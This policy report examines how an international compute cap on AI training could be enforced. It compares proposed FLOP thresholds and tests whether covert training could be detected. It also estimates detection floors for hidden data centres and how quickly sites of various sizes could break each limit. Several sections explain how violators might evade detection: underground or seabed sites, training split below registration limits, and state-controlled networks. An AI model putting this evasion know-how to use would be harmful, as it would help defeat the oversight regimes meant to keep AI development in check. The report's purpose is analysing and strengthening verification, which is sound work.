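# Enforcing a compute-based AI moratorium: whether hidden coordination can be detected, and which states must take part

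## What a compute-based moratorium forbids and what enforcing it involves

A compute-based moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI) bans using more than a set amount of computation, or compute, to train an AI system. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The main proposals set the limit somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Most people who want such a ban fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it.

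Enforcement depends largely on whether a violator could train a forbidden system in secret. One argument is that this would be very hard, because a project on that scale would have to coordinate many machines and people, and outsiders can detect the communication this requires, much as security teams detect networks of infected computers. The opposing worry is that the site of a small enough project would look like any other building with servers in it. How small a forbidden project could be depends on the compute limit the ban sets.

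### Domestic pauses, voluntary slowdowns and moratoriums

A government can order a pause, but the order binds only developers within its borders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Aguirre (2025) adds in *Keep the Future Human* that developers can generally avoid a local prohibition by moving elsewhere. Companies may also slow down voluntarily, but any of them can resume at any time.

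An international moratorium binds states by agreement, and each state must then restrain the companies and agencies in its jurisdiction. Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted an early version, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would mainly ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. No such moratorium is in force as of October 2026. Scher and colleagues provide a full draft text for one but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

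### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are useful. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network learns general patterns from a very large body of data, then use post-training to improve particular skills and behaviour. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a popular product answers millions of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI computation was already used for inference.

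The same AI chips can train a new model or serve an existing one, so an inspector who finds a busy data centre still has to establish which it is doing. AI chips are specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of operations at once. Their capacity is commonly compared with that of the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100-equivalent is any hardware of that capacity. FLOP measures the total work in a training run, while FLOP/s measures a machine's speed. Developers link many chips by fast cables into a cluster, which works as a single computer, and house clusters in data centres.

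Regulators focus on compute because data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are hard to control. Anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are public. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Large numbers of them are conspicuous, and by Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and an auditor can count chips and look up their speed. Few firms can make them, also. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that etch advanced chips, as Aguirre notes, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the vast majority of the chips.

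These advantages apply to compute in large quantities. Sastry and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and others at universities and policy institutes, do not argue for a moratorium, and they list several ways the case for governing compute could weaken. Owners could put data centres underground or inside other industrial sites, developers might learn to spread training over many locations, and small specialised models might turn out to be dangerous without needing much computation. They also report that critics of licensing expect such rules to keep out competitors and concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

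### Where the proposals draw the line

The most detailed current proposal, which is also the strictest, comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns for a halt. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring throughout, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, including any further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can stop people from using the released models, but governments could still prevent substantial improvements to them, which is the purpose of the post-training limit.

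A training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit costs about a million dollars, according to a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post on its choice of thresholds. The limit is well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, completed in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would forbid repeating that run.

Other proposals would allow much more. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation behind a model's output, in training and in operation, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) sets the same 10^27 FLOP cap, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Miotti's earlier paper with Wasil, *Taking control* (2023), recommended a much lower global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as roughly the size of ChatGPT.

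*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is less clear. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling often cited in regulatory proposals, and says that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same number as a strict prohibition. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so that reading deserves some weight, but the earlier text describes a trigger at least as much as a ban.

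For enforcement, what matters is how much hardware each line corresponds to. The time a training run takes is

time = C ÷ (n × s × u),

where C is the total compute in FLOP, n the number of chips, s the speed of one chip and u the share of that speed which the run actually achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast as in 16-bit, and a u of one half, which they call realistic but optimistic. The two factors cancel, and each chip contributes about 990 trillion useful FLOP every second. Sixteen H100s then reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to a violator who is willing to wait 100 days.

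| Proposal | Ban above | Oversight from | Limits on hardware or speed | H100s needed to reach the ban line in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents | about 120 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (possibly a trigger for scrutiny) | none given | none given | about 1,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) | about 120,000 |
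| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Reports from 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) | about 120,000 |

Enforcers of a ban at 10^27 FLOP would have to find sites with roughly a hundred thousand chips, while a ban at 10^24 FLOP would require them to find sites a thousand times smaller or accept that some will escape detection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose the lower limit knowing this. It argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system requires, so the limit should be well below any amount that might be enough. It gave little weight to ease of monitoring, and it acknowledges that enforcers probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

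Existing law is a poor guide to the choice because it serves a different purpose. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models whose providers take on extra duties (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), but the threshold doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training at a tenth of that level.

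Any fixed compute limit becomes outdated as better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, and a training run that now takes 16 H100s two years would take them a week. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes the recent pace is even faster. Because of this trend, its draft agreement restricts research as well as training. Monitored runs could use only methods from an approved list, and states would prohibit work on new techniques that lead towards superintelligence. Aguirre acknowledges that his own plan has the same weakness and that compute might one day become largely irrelevant as a measure, in which case regulators would need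 rules about risk or capability.

### The registration rule

Limits on training are hard to apply to hardware that nobody has listed. Scher and colleagues would therefore require every set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a task together.

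Governments would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find these clusters, gather them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the agreement's technical body would have to approve each transfer. Smaller sets could stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody combines them or rotates them among sites to avoid scrutiny. Undeclared compute means chips that the rule covers but the enforcing body does not know about. The threshold is 16 chips because, by the arithmetic above, an owner who stays below it can reach the monitored range in a week but needs two years to reach the prohibited one.

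### Three tasks for enforcers

Koopmanschap and Barten write for the Existential Risk Observatory, another organisation that favours international limits. They derive three tasks from the principle that wherever enough hardware exists to break the agreement, that hardware must be under control.

Enforcers must prevent forbidden uses of the chips they already monitor. Inspectors would have physical access to each site, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun parts of a declared workload to check the owner's description, and cut the power if doubts remained. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to suffice, even for fairly small facilities, because inspectors know where every chip is.

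The regime must also cover newly made chips. Enforcers would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility, refuse transfers to anyone outside the regime, and halt production at any factory they could not track. So few companies can make advanced AI chips that governments could, in the worst case, stop production altogether.

Enforcers would also look for existing chips that their owners have not declared, using satellite images, electricity records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. If they controlled all new chip production, they would need to search only once, when a state joined, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards. But they could not fall back on cutting the power or closing the factory, because they cannot shut down a facility they have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this search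 becomes unworkable sooner than the other tasks as the forbidden amount of compute shrinks, because a hidden site below some size, the detection floor, would probably go unnoticed.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight of the proposals by task, and they list none for finding hidden chips in Aguirre's proposal or in that of Al Ramiah and colleagues. Their own analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and legal obstacles, and it does not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen to a state caught cheating. They also doubt that a hidden cluster's data traffic would help much in finding it, because the chips exchange most of that traffic inside the building. The argument that violators must communicate would matter most if a violator had to divide the work among several sites and send the traffic over outside networks.

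## The argument that violators must communicate and can therefore be caught

Supporters of a moratorium often assume that nobody could train a powerful AI system without outsiders noticing. In a 2026 forum exchange, one supporter asked whether such training wouldn't remain "observable and disruptable" for decades. Another participant thought there were many ways to disguise AI systems spread across many sites, and doubted that a slowdown begun today would hold for more than five to ten years. The first agreed that finished systems would be hard to police once they were running in many places, but argued that training was different because splitting a run among many sites takes at least as many chips as doing it at one, and probably more.

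The 2023 Brookings commentary *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that violations would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower. Uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless permitted uses. The commentary addressed a purely American moratorium that relied on companies to report on themselves, so it did not consider the registers, inspections and chip tracking in later proposals. Its point about permitted uses still applies to them.

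### Five premises

Nobody seems to have published the argument from communication as a complete chain of reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) comes closest. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), it argues that a hidden network would need so many sites, and so many technicians to look after them, that somebody would give it away. A reconstruction of the general argument needs five premises:

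1. A prohibited system needs more compute than anyone can hide at one site.
2. Violators must therefore pool machines, people or both.
3. Pooling requires communication.
4. The communication leaves traces that observers can tell apart from innocent activity.
5. Observers find the traces, and establish who is responsible, in time to act.

If all five are true, enforcers will catch violators before they finish a prohibited system, but that conclusion no longer follows if any one is false. A violator who can hide enough chips in one building has no need to link it to others. Someone who can do the whole job alone has no need to communicate with anyone. Partners who agreed on a plan before the ban and could work separately would give observers nothing to intercept. Violators can even communicate a great deal safely if their messages look like ordinary business. Discovery after training has finished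 may be too late, because the violator can copy the weights and send them elsewhere.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together a 59 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the figure is 33 per cent. These are the odds that the argument works. The odds of catching a violator could be higher, since enforcers have other ways to find one.

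### Machines and people

Coordination here can mean communication between machines or between people. Machines training one model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. The exchange is automatic, and for a large model each update may contain billions of numbers. People coordinate when they buy chips, rent buildings, hire staff and agree on what to tell outsiders. They can do much of this in a few words, face to face, but every supplier and colleague they deal with learns something about the project.

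The first premise is only about machines. It gives violators a reason to link several sites, but a violator with a single site still has to find people to build and run it. The argument about people therefore starts from the premise that a prohibited system takes more skilled work than one person can do. A commenter in a 2023 forum thread on the proposed six-month moratorium wrote that the leaders of a secret project need competent staff who will keep quiet, but can't ask candidates whether they will without telling them too much. Another participant noted that the list of contributors to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, ran to about three pages. The first commenter offered Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a possible counterexample, but didn't know how many employees had been in on it.

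Enforcers could make recruitment even riskier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations, in which undercover agents look for researchers willing to join a covert project or chip owners willing to rent to one. After a few such operations, anyone who received a genuine offer would have to wonder whether it was a trap.

Evidence about whether violators can be caught through their machines is of little use in judging whether they can be caught through people, and vice versa. Analysts who could recognise training traffic perfectly would still miss a project that kept all of its traffic inside one building, and the traffic might be unrecognisable even if insiders nearly always talked. Because Brookings' objection makes an exception for whistleblowers, it is strong against the claim that violators can be caught through their machines but much weaker against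 the claim that they can be caught through people.

### Noticing, attributing and proving

Observers detect a violation when they notice that something prohibited may be happening. They must then attribute it to whoever is responsible and prove it to whoever decides on a response. From an unexplained electricity load, they may be able to infer that somebody is running a lot of equipment, but not what the equipment does. A whistleblower can immediately name the people in charge, but other governments may want physical evidence before they act on one person's word.

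How much enforcers have to prove depends on what the agreement counts as a breach. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, keeping an unregistered cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is already a violation, so inspectors who find one need not show what its chips were used for. States also promise not to use deliberate concealment that impedes other states' monitoring, so hiding a site can be a breach in itself.

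Sites below the limit are harder to police because each is legal on its own, so enforcers have to show that its owner linked it to others for a prohibited run. MIRI accepts that the owner could deny wrongdoing. It hopes that inspectors would find evidence on one machine that led them to the rest of the network, but concedes that the owner could make this difficult by disguising the connections.

The fifth premise also sets a deadline. Breakout time is the time a violator needs, from the first breach, to finish a prohibited system, and enforcement works only if

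time to notice + time to attribute + time to prove and decide + time to intervene < breakout time.

On the assumptions used earlier, about 120 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If investigators took two months to notice such a run and another month to trace its owner, governments would have about ten days left to agree on a response and carry it out. Violators who first have to acquire the chips need longer and must deal with sellers.

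### One hidden data centre

Intercepting internet traffic would achieve little against a violator who fits everything into one building. Whether a prohibited run would fit depends on the compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *Is a pause enforceable?* that searches for hidden sites become unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that this threshold is higher if owners actively conceal the sites. The 120 H100s in the example above are far below the threshold, but crossing a limit of 10^27 FLOP in the same 100 days would take about 120,000 H100s, twelve times the 10,000 estimate. If their estimate is right, the first premise is plausible for the loosest proposals and false for the strictest one.

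Enforcers might still find the building. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online companion to two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the power use of one AI chip to that of an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, needs large transmission lines and gives off distinctive heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists infrared images from satellites or aircraft among the tools for finding such sites. It also proposes that inspectors check declared data centres against their declared designs, as nuclear inspectors do, to rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

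A power line or a warm roof can expose a hidden data centre without anyone intercepting communication, so enforcement that succeeds this way does not depend on the five premises. The argument about people still applies, because builders, electricians and technicians have to know that the data centre exists.

### A dispersed network

A violator could instead split the work among many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs by one organisation at several sites, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from runs in which many contributors supply machines, as with the model INTELLECT-1. One organisation can keep the plan secret among its own employees, while a project with many contributors has to recruit outsiders, any of whom might be an informant.

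Lennart Heim, who co-wrote Sastry and colleagues' paper, and his fellow researcher Konstantin Pilz think people exaggerate the danger of decentralised training. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the news site Transformer, they say that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough compute for the most advanced models, even if they combine several locations. The article adds that anyone who made the sites small enough to hide would have to connect them with huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, and that governments could easily track the construction. But it warns that this could change as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by scoring its attempts and requires chips to exchange updates less often.

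Later work casts more doubt on relying on cables to catch violators. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concludes that very large runs over ordinary internet connections are probably feasible, though less efficient. The difficulty of gathering enough chips holds such projects back. By December 2025, the largest models trained this way had used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models overall, and Epoch AI did not expect decentralized training to catch up this decade.

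That is reassuring only if the limit is high. The largest active network that Epoch AI found had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, it would take 35 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 13 days to reach 10^24. The network operates openly, and attracting so many machines in secret might be much harder.

MIRI's case for catching a hidden network relies mainly on the people needed to run it. Its post estimates that a secret run on the scale of today's most advanced models would require tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI proposes tightening the registration rule so that it also covers clusters whose chips have more than a set amount of memory. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of evasion and force violators to use five times as many sites. MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation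 secret. Outside confirmation would be valuable, because the figures come from a simulator that extrapolates published results to untested scales and MIRI favours a halt.

The estimate is also for a far larger project than the smallest one MIRI's draft agreement would forbid. A violator with 120 H100s could split them among fewer than ten sites, each below the original registration limit, if doing so didn't reduce efficiency. The memory rule and realistic efficiency losses would raise the number, but probably only to dozens of sites, which a small group of people who trust each other could maintain. Failing to detect a run of that size may not matter much if dangerous systems need far more compute.

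Some enforcement methods work better than others against dispersed training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip will remain useful when violators spread training over fairly small clusters, except when they use networks of thousands of consumer devices, which measures aimed at AI chips would miss. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that proposals to govern compute often assume large, detectable clusters, and argues that regulators also need rules designed to catch dispersed training.

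### A state that controls its own networks

A government that breaks the agreement can use its own telephone and internet companies. Foreign investigators cannot expect those companies to hand over their records, and the government may be able to keep the traffic on domestic lines that no foreign agency can tap. Even if the traces are easy to recognise, as the fourth premise requires, they might never reach anyone who would object. A government also has more influence over its declared data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government might blur the difference between training and inference there, so that a prohibited training run looks like a permitted service.

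Other states would have to rely on national technical means, such as their own satellites and signals intelligence, which they can use without the observed state's permission. In their draft, Scher and colleagues expect each member to use these tools to check on the others. The draft encourages members to support similar monitoring of states outside the agreement but does not require it.

A state can also choose staff for their loyalty, watch them and punish anyone who talks. Reporting a secret project to the authorities is useless if they are running it. The draft therefore offers whistleblowers and their families asylum or other protection abroad, travel documents and help leaving safely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends that world leaders publicly declare covert work a serious offence, even for people acting on a superior's orders. It concedes that such declarations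 would discourage secret projects but would not verify that there are none.

Attributing a state's violation may be relatively easy, because analysts who find a large guarded site with its own power supply will have little doubt about which government is responsible. Acting on the discovery is harder, because no court or police force can compel a powerful state to stop. Some sceptics in online debates suspect that the leading powers would all want to cheat and would deliberately negotiate weak monitoring, in which case nobody would be eager to look for violations. MIRI argues that a coalition in control of advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter violations even if some states stayed outside the agreement. That would be less effective against a state that can make good chips itself.

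### A lone developer

Someone who builds a dangerous system alone from published research has no partners to contact and no other sites to connect. The developer depends on the work of many people, but those people coordinated in public before the project began. Downloading their papers and released models looks the same whether a student or a violator does it. Monitoring published research might expose people who break the rules openly, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests, but it would miss a developer who publishes nothing.

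Campaigners for a moratorium acknowledge the problem. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* says that if powerful AI could ever be trained on widely available consumer hardware, the necessary controls would be onerous and would fail sooner. *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, an article in the online magazine Persuasion, says the resources required could become too small to monitor within a few years, and gives this as a reason to act quickly. Sceptics can use the same prediction to argue that a moratorium would not last.

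The disagreement is largely about how far algorithms can improve. One forum commenter argued that a permanent moratorium would eventually have to control every personal computer. Another replied that this was true only if progress could continue indefinitely, and that physical limits or enforcement might stop it. The supporter in the 2026 exchange also doubted that the trend would continue, because a model has to absorb a certain amount of information no matter how efficient its training is.

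The pace matters as well as the limit. A single H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the required compute falls threefold each year, as mentioned earlier, the same chip could achieve the same result in one year after a little over three years of progress. A system that needs 10^27 FLOP today would come within its reach about six years after that.

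## How small a hidden computing site can be before it is missed

The argument from communication depends on the premise that nobody can hide enough compute for a prohibited system at a single site. Testing this premise requires estimating the detection floor, which is the size below which a site goes unnoticed, and how long a site of that size would take to reach the compute limit.

### What a data centre looks like from above

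Analysts already use commercial satellite images to find and measure data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

Cooling is the main clue because AI chips produce so much heat in so little space. Developers pack them tightly so that the chips can exchange data quickly. A rack occupying about half a square metre of floor can draw over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks in other data centres commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Air cannot carry that much heat away efficiently from AI racks, so operators pump liquid past the chips and release the heat outdoors through cooling towers or chillers. From above, the chillers look like rectangular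 boxes with fans on top.

The number and size of the fans also indicate how much power the site uses. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Its other estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values, although it had adjusted its model to fit some of those values. The method also works where permits are unavailable. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, updated in November 2026, satellite images and company disclosures suggest that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

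But Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases before it looks for them in images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county and noticed a large area of cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. A violator would try to avoid giving anyone such a lead.

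Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In September 2026, just 86 sites accounted for 44 per cent of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The rest may be missing because the researchers give priority to large sites and have concentrated on the United States, rather than because it is hidden. They acknowledge that many data centres below 100 MW could be missing and that these could add up to a lot of compute.

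Some large sites also have no obvious fans outside, which are the main clue. Amazon's standard data centre is one example, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not always distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Infrared images can help, because a data centre that runs constantly may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

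Nuclear inspectors work with similar uncertainty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states have declared and to plan its visits. Inspectors could likewise use images to choose which suspected data centres to visit, and then find out what was inside.

### What electricity records add

Data centres draw power at a fairly constant rate, whereas the power use of most commercial buildings varies a lot over the day. Enforcers could therefore search electricity companies' records for large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 10 MW.

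Relatively few data centres are that large. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 per cent confidence, that there were between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is probably an undercount, because data on China and on companies' private data centres are incomplete. Inspectors could work through that many sites, but the list would also have to include smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

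The list of sites to check grows quickly as the sites get smaller. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, which is enough for about 100 H100s. In the United States, millions of ordinary businesses have loads in the same range, including many that run refrigeration or telephone equipment around the clock. Electricity companies would also have to share their records, and they have none for a site that generates its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using the records alongside satellite images. The records may reveal a building that looks ordinary in the images but uses a suspicious amount of electricity.

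### Where the 10 MW floor comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcers to find most sites above their floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, because of the cooling equipment. The chips and other equipment for a 10 MW site fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the site also needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, so several towers beside a building that small look odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

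The only direct test cited is of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Four misses are a small sample, and no site tested was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest site the program can detect could be nearer 3,000 H100-equivalents than 10,000.

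Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis. It shows that detection is possible at that size, but it does not show that smaller sites would escape, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Detection may also be harder than the figure suggests, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many buildings the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country, and inspectors would have to rule out every one.

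Converting megawatts into chips adds more uncertainty. The 10,000 figure assumes about one kilowatt per H100. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW including servers and networking, so 10 MW would supply only about 6,700. The estimate for Huawei's site implies 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 10 MW would supply fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents of that hardware. But satellites reveal cooling equipment rather than compute, so a site just under 10 MW will be able to do more training as chips become more efficient.

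### Chips with no known owner

Sales figures are another way to estimate how much could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China in general and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

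Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This is not very reassuring, since a million chips would be enough for ten sites of 100,000 each.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership but not location or use, and its figures for China exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI's work on smuggling cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests a Singaporean cloud provider has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. If that is right, the missing chips could fill a site above the detection floor. A compulsory register would narrow such gaps, but only for the chips it covered.

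### Sites built to be hidden

The 10 MW floor applies only if the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that enforcers cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, but acknowledge that researchers have barely studied how much a determined owner could hide.

Scher and colleagues also believe that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. Building one takes many people and a lot of equipment. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which is much larger, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Epoch AI argues that this makes the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, somewhat misleading. But Abilene was a commercial project that nobody was trying to hide, so it is weak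 evidence about what a government could do if it put secrecy first.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. Companies have already put small data centres on the seabed, and the study found that powering and cooling a large one would be feasible. Maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a part by hand, which they cannot do inside a sealed underwater container. A state could install spare equipment and work around the failures, but the project would cost more and take longer.

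Satellites would probably not detect the heat from such a site once it was running, and its sound would be hard to distinguish from that of other electrical equipment along the coast. Teague and colleagues think enforcers would be more likely to notice its construction. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables needed, and few shipyards can make the containers. Repairs would bring ships back to the site, giving observers more chances to spot it.

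The study concludes that a violator would find it easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building than the seabed. At either, staff and deliveries would attract less attention, and technicians could reach the machines. Such sites might be easier to detect once operating, but their construction would be much easier to hide. Ruling out the seabed therefore does little to support the first premise.

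Enforcers can catch construction only if someone is watching at the time. Teague and colleagues note that a cable laid before a verification regime began might be indistinguishable from commercial work. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a search of each state when it joins, which would face the same problem because any hidden site would already exist. Old satellite images could help. Epoch AI uses them to work out when builders cleared a site and put on the roofs.

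*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for underground sites with the geophysical methods that governments already use to detect digging. But the sensors have to be near the suspected site, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The initial suspicion may come from suppliers' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, and that the sellers' records could reveal a hidden site.

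### How long a hidden site would need

The table shows how quickly sites of different sizes could break each proposed limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work this out, so the figures are an original calculation using the earlier formula for training time. It assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s and that the training run achieves 30 per cent of this. Ten thousand chips then perform about 3 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 3.9 days.

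| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 390 days | 11 years | 107 years | 1,070 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 39 days | 390 days | 11 years | 107 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 days | 39 days | 390 days | 11 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days | 390 days |

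These assumptions are cautious. Every run in the table would be more than three times as fast with the 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilisation used in the earlier estimates.

With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the first premise fails. A site at the detection floor could exceed the limit in less than a week, and one a hundred times smaller could do so in about 13 months. Scher and colleagues propose this limit and say it would be "somewhat impractical" for people to reach it with undeclared chips. On these assumptions, that is true of sets small enough to escape their registration rule, since 16 H100s would need almost seven years, but an unregistered cluster of 1,000 would need only 39 days. Their proposal therefore depends on owners declaring such clusters or on enforcers finding them by other means, such as informants and sales records.

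MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification warns that monitoring large data centres would encourage cheaters to spread training across many smaller ones, and it recommends tracking chips instead. Under a low compute limit, a cheater could avoid attention by using just one small data centre, which would not need to communicate with any other site.

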